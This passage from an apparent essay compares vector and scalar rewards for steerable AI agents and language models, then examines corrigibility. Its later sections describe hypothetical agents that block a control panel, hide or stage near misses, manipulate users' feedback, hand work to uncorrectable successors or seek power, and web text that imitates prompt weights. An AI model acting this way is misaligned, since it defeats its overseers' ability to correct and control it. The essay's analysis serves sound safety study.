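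A robot that had stored only the scores 8, 4 and 2 couldn't do this. A score of 8 could have come from (10, 0), which scores 2 at the new weights, or from (5, 20), which scores 17. The robot could work out the vectors if it had also recorded each policy's score at a second set of weights. Policy A scores 5 with equal weights, and only (10, 0) scores both 8 and 5. But this takes as many sets of weights as there are objectives, which amounts to storing the vector in another form.

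Stored vectors let the owner change the rule as well as the weights. If the owner decides to maximise the smaller of the two returns, the robot can look up its vectors and choose B, which it would not choose under any fixed weights.

Recomputing the weighted sums is enough only if the robot has already learned the best policy under the new weights. Suppose the robot can turn left or right. Turning left leads to a choice between (10, 0) and (0, 10), and turning right leads to (4, 4). Under the old weights, the robot learned to take (10, 0) after turning left, so its stored estimate for left is (10, 0). Under the new weights, left appears to be worth 2 and right is worth 4, so the robot turns right, even though turning left and then taking (0, 10) would have been worth 8. Byrnes's design for inspecting an agent has this limitation because it learns separate values for a single policy.

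### Learning for many weights

Multi-policy learning deals with this by preparing policies for the other weights in advance. For fixed weighted sums, the robot needs only A and C. If B were (6, 6), it would be best for task weights between 0.4 and 0.6, and the robot would need all three.

Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, point out that such an agent can switch policies at once when its user or the user's preferences change. People who find their priorities hard to put into numbers can choose a policy directly. The agent can also infer the weights. Harland and colleagues built an agent that watches a person's reaction after each action. If the person seems displeased, the agent apologises, revises its model of what they want and selects another policy.

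The number of possible settings grows quickly with the number of objectives. If a designer trained a separate policy for every setting in steps of 10%, two objectives would need 11 policies, three would need 66, and ten would need 92,378. Vamplew and colleagues mention the ten basic human values from a psychological theory as a possible set of objectives. They add that most existing algorithms are efficient only for small numbers of objectives, and most research uses two to four.

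A weight-conditioned policy avoids storing so many policies by using a single network that takes both the state and the weights as input. During training, the designer varies the weights, and the network learns what to do at each setting. What it learns at one setting can help at nearby ones.

With vector records, this training needs less new experience because an agent can reuse old experience at new weights. A step worth (2, −1) counts as 1.4 at weights of (0.8, 0.2) and as −0.4 at (0.2, 0.8). *LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to train a set of policies for simulated robots. Each entry in its reward vector estimates what one teacher wants, based on that teacher's comparisons of pairs of behaviours. All the policies learn from a shared record of every policy's past steps. When a teacher's new comparisons change an estimate, the program recalculates the rewards for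 the whole record.

### Steerable language models

Developers usually train a language model to follow one set of priorities. *One Model for All*, from 2026, describes this as committing to a single average preference that the developer chooses, and proposes *One Model for All*'s alternative of training once and steering later. Researchers have tried several ways to build such a model, mostly with two or three objectives such as helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. They differ in how many models someone has to keep for M objectives and N settings of the weights:

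| Approach | Models kept | How new weights take effect |
|---|---|---|
| Train at each setting | N | The user picks the model for those weights |
| Merge specialists | M | A program averages the specialists' parameters in those proportions |
| Mix predictions | M | A program blends the specialists' predictions for every token |
| Target scores in the prompt | 1 | A program converts the weights into scores for the model to aim at |
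| Weights in the prompt | 1 | The model reads the weights and follows them |

Lee, Cho and Park's MAESTRO method, described in *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026), uses the last approach. A prompt might begin "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", followed by the user's question. In training, the program draws a set of weights, the model writes an answer, and a separate reward function scores the answer on each objective. The reward is the weighted sum of those scores.

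The range of trade-offs the model learned depended on the weights used in training. When the program drew mostly balanced weights, the model learned a good range between harmlessness and helpfulness, but its range between humour and helpfulness collapsed. Drawing more extreme weights restored it. Lee and colleagues therefore had the program shift training towards the weights at which the current model scores worst. Some of this training may be wasted, because a low score can also mean that the objectives conflict and nothing better is possible.

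MAESTRO achieved the best range of trade-offs on most of the tested tasks. Training it took 8.95 GPU-hours, less than half as many as any alternative and about a tenth as many as training a separate model for each setting.

Merging specialists can work much less well. Tan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compromise*, compared several methods on a model with eight billion parameters, giving equal weight to helpfulness and harmlessness. Reward models scored the answers on each objective, and another language model judged them separately:

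| Model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Judge's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| First specialist | −0.35 | 1.12 | 6.13 |
| Second specialist | 1.91 | −1.23 | 7.13 |
| Merged specialists | −0.68 | −0.09 | 6.18 |
| Target scores in the prompt | 1.42 | −0.10 | 6.49 |
| Tan and colleagues' method | 1.93 | 0.18 | 7.49 |

The reward models scored the merged model as less helpful than either specialist. The judge also gave the second specialist, trained on only one reward, a higher average score than the merged model or the model with target scores in its prompt. Scores varied widely between answers from the same model, so the smaller gaps may mean little. Even so, a model set halfway between two objectives may not behave like a compromise between them.

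Tan and colleagues' own method did best, but it takes the weights as a fixed input and changes their effect during training. When an answer is bad for harmlessness but good for helpfulness, the method shrinks the penalty for harm to allow exploration during training. With a temperature setting of 1 and a helpfulness advantage of 2, the penalty shrinks to about 24% of its normal size, so a weight of 0.5 acts like 0.12. Their proof that this distortion fades as training converges rests on several assumptions. Early in training, the weight might restrain harmful answers less than the person who chose it expected.

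In tests from the 2026 paper on the MATO method, models trained on several rewards responded smoothly to changes in the weights but were more likely to exploit weaknesses in the reward models without giving useful answers. Ordinary models that received the weights in a prompt gave better answers but followed the weights less reliably. MAESTRO also puts the weights in the prompt, so the difference probably comes from training the model to follow them.

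### The same control with a scalar reward

MAESTRO is already close to what defenders of scalar reward would propose. They would answer Byrnes by including the weights w in the agent's observations and giving the agent the scalar reward w·r, where r is the reward vector. The weights are then one more fact about the agent's situation, like the time of day. If the weights stay fixed during a run, this is the usual reduction for a weighted sum, and it preserves the full ranking of policies at every setting of the weights.

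Byrnes is therefore right to doubt a single objective function if the weights are built into it, but not if it takes them as an input. A designer can allow for other rules in the same way. For example, the designer could add an input that switches the agent to maximising the smaller total, as long as the agent has the memory this rule requires.

The agent still has to practise with a wide range of weights, and it can't respond to an objective that nobody included. Both limits also apply to a weight-conditioned agent with a vector reward. The vector's remaining advantage is in training, because a program can reuse old experience if it keeps r but not if it keeps only w·r. MAESTRO also keeps the vector during training. It estimates how good each answer is for every objective separately and combines the estimates just before it updates the model.

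Silver and Sutton's proposal goes further, because users' feedback changes the reward function itself. The agent learns to maximise whatever number the current function returns, while a slower process revises the function to make users more satisfied. Silver and Sutton expect people could often correct a bad reward function by trial and error. If an agent made too many paperclips, for example, signs of human concern could change its reward before it used up the Earth's resources. They compare this to how people revise the goals they set for each other, and acknowledge that it offers "no guarantee of perfect alignment".

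Silver and Sutton don't discuss whether a capable agent would let people revise its reward. They acknowledge that people have fewer opportunities to intervene when agents work alone for long periods. In a footnote, they suggest that one could view users' feedback as the agent's overall reward. An agent with that objective could get more reward by helping people, but also by persuading them to say they were satisfied.

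Byrnes responded in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. He agrees that new agents will gain superhuman abilities mainly by learning from experience, but he doesn't think Silver and Sutton have solved the problem of aligning them.

### Whether the agent would accept the change

If the robot has weights of 0.9 on task and 0.1 on safety, it follows A, which is worth 9 a day. Its owner plans to switch the weights to 0.1 and 0.9 tomorrow, and the robot will then follow C. If the robot judges tomorrow by today's weights, C is worth only 1, so the switch lowers the day's value by 8. The robot would accept any smaller loss to prevent the switch. It might block the way to the control panel, or hide a near miss that would have prompted the owner to act.

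The designer could instead score each day by the weights in force on that day. C is then worth 9 tomorrow, the same as A is worth today, and the robot has no reason to interfere. But this depends on the two policies being equally good at what they do. The next table gives the robot's score for tomorrow with and without the switch:

| Return of C | Score if the weights stay the same | Score after the switch | Effect on the robot |
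|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 10) | 9 | 9 | No reason to interfere |
| (0, 5) | 9 | 4.5 | Would give up to 4.5 to prevent the switch |
| (0, 20) | 9 | 18 | Would give up to 9 to bring it about |

In the last row, the robot might stage a near miss so that the owner puts more weight on safety. Scoring an agent by the current weights therefore gives it a reason to steer people towards the weights that are easiest to satisfy. Similarly, if the reward of the agent that apologises depended on people's reactions, it could learn to hide whatever displeased them.

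The scalar agent with weights in its observation has this motive to influence the weights if they can change during a run, because its reward is always w·r under the current weights. The motive doesn't arise in MAESTRO's training, because the program sets the weights before the model writes its answer and the answer can't change them for that run. A robot that works for months while its owner watches and adjusts it has far more opportunity to influence the weights.

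All of this assumes that the agent plans to maximise its score. As Turner argues, training may not produce such an agent. But an agent that cares about finishing deliveries, for whatever reason, could still object to a change that would make it deliver fewer.

### Removing the motive to interfere

In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues study the general form of this problem. They call an agent corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it, and point out that agents have reasons by default to resist changes to their preferences. Their main example is a button that should make an agent shut down. The agent should neither prevent people from pressing the button nor trick them into pressing it, and any new agents it builds should obey the button too. Similarly, the robot shouldn't hand its deliveries to a second robot whose weights nobody can change.

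One approach is to adjust the agent's reward to cancel what it would gain or lose from a switch in weights. Armstrong and O'Rourke describe several such schemes in *“Indifference” methods for managing agent rewards* (2017). If the switch lowers the robot's expected score from 9 to 4.5, the designer adds 4.5 when it happens. If the switch raises the score from 9 to 18, the designer subtracts 9. The robot's expected score is 9 either way, so it has no reason to influence its owner's decision.

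The amount the designer adds has to match the robot's own expectations. If the robot knows that C will actually yield (0, 6), which is worth 5.4, but the designer still adds 4.5, the robot gains 0.9 from the switch and has a reason to cause it. Soares and colleagues also found that indifference isn't enough. An indifferent robot won't resist the control panel, but it has no reason to protect it, so it would remove the panel if that made it slightly lighter and faster.

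*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) considers agents that evaluate their plans with their present reward function. Such an agent gains nothing by replacing the function with one easier to satisfy, because the result would still score badly under the present function. But if the agent foresees that it will act differently after a change, it has a reason to keep its present function, like the robot that would give up 8.

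They show that the agent loses this reason if it plans as though it will always follow its present function. The robot then expects 9 a day whatever its owner intends, so it has nothing to gain from interfering. But it also can't prepare for the change. Five minutes before the owner puts safety first, it might start moving a heavy load that will be dangerous to leave half-finished.

They also discuss agents that treat people's feedback as evidence about a fixed but unknown preference. Deceiving the owner would only give such an agent worse evidence. This approach works well when people are revealing what they wanted all along, but less well for the warehouse owner, whose priorities change when visitors arrive.

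None of these methods requires a vector reward. A designer with a vector could add an objective that penalises interference, but a large enough gain would outweigh the penalty, as it did for the pebble agent. If people can also adjust the penalty's weight, one mistaken setting could remove the protection.

### Adjustable agents and power

Turner and Tadepalli raise a broader concern about adjustable agents in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022). They call a decision rule retargetable if changing its parameters can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. They prove that, under certain conditions, most parameter settings make such a rule keep more options open, which is part of what they mean by seeking power. Their result extends earlier theorems of this kind, which covered agents that choose optimally, to many agents that don't.

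Suppose a robot with three objectives must go through one of two doors. The first door leads only to a return of (10, 0, 0), while the second lets the robot choose between (0, 10, 0) and (0, 0, 10). The designer assigns trade-off weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to the objectives in some order. The second door is better unless the first objective has the largest weight, so it is better in four of the six possible orders. In general, if the larger set of outcomes contains n copies of the smaller one, the larger set is as good or better in at least n/(n + 1) of the rearranged settings. Here n is 2, which gives two-thirds.

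The theorem counts every rearrangement equally, but designers don't choose settings at random. If they always care most about the first objective, their robot always takes the first door. The theorem also requires the outcomes to be similar enough to swap. If the second door led only to (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the first door would be better in all six orders. The result is a reason to check whether an agent gains from having more options, but it doesn't give the probability that a particular agent will seek power.

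Weights that change during a run can add to the pressure. Suppose the robot must choose a door today, each of the six orders is equally likely tomorrow, and its score will use tomorrow's weights. The first door is worth about 3.3 on average and the second is worth 5, because the second lets the robot wait to see which objective matters. Choosing the second door is useful if the extra option behind it is an empty corridor, but the owner may not want the robot to choose it if the extra option is access to every computer in the building.

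A scalar agent with the weights in its observation would choose the same door. Many scalar agents whose designers change the reward and retrain them would too, because they are also retargetable. The theorem is not a reason to prefer one form of reward to the other, but it is a reason not to treat adjustability as safe in itself.

### Who sets the weights

Even if an agent accepts every change, someone has to decide who may make them. Lee and colleagues' example prompt pairs a question about making a bomb with a setting of 80% harmless, but they intend users to be able to choose any weights. A user who set harmlessness to zero would be asking the model to ignore the interests of everyone the bomb might hurt. Weights in a prompt are also ordinary text, so a web page or email that the model reads might be able to imitate them.

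Letting users adjust the weights only within limits, such as a minimum weight for safety, doesn't guarantee a minimum level of safety. If the warehouse owner must give safety a weight of at least 0.3 and chooses 0.3, A scores 7 and C scores 3, so the robot can still follow A, which has no safety at all. Requiring every run to meet a safety threshold works better, because it rules out A at any weights.

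People may also have different but legitimate priorities. Suppose half the warehouse staff want weights of (0.9, 0.1) and the other half want (0.1, 0.9). The first group then values A at 9, B at 4 and C at 1, while the second values them at 1, 4 and 9. Under the average weights of (0.5, 0.5), A and C tie and B comes last, so one group would get an option it values at only 1. Vamplew and colleagues warn that averaging can neglect minorities in this way.

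They describe two alternatives that treat each group's score as an objective. The generalised Gini function gives more weight to whoever is worse off. With weights of 0.8 on the lower score and 0.2 on the higher, A and C each get 2.6 and B gets 4. Nash social welfare multiplies the scores and takes the square root, which gives 3 for A and C and 4 for B. If the first group exaggerates by reporting all its scores as ten times higher, A becomes the highest-scoring option under the Gini function, while B remains the highest under Nash social welfare.

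Another option is to give each group its own policy. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) proposes an algorithm that sorts people into groups with similar priorities, then learns weights and a policy for each group. This suits personal assistants, but staff who share one robot still have to agree on a policy or take turns. The algorithm assumes that people nearly agree on what each value means and differ mainly in how much it matters to them. If one group takes "safety" to mean avoiding injuries and another takes it to mean protecting the goods, they will want different behaviour even if they give safety the same weight.

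People can set weights badly even when they know exactly what they want. An owner who wants slightly more safety might lower the task weight a little too far, causing the robot to switch from A to C and stop making deliveries. If the control panel showed the expected return on each objective before applying a new setting, the owner would see the jump in advance and could ask for B directly.
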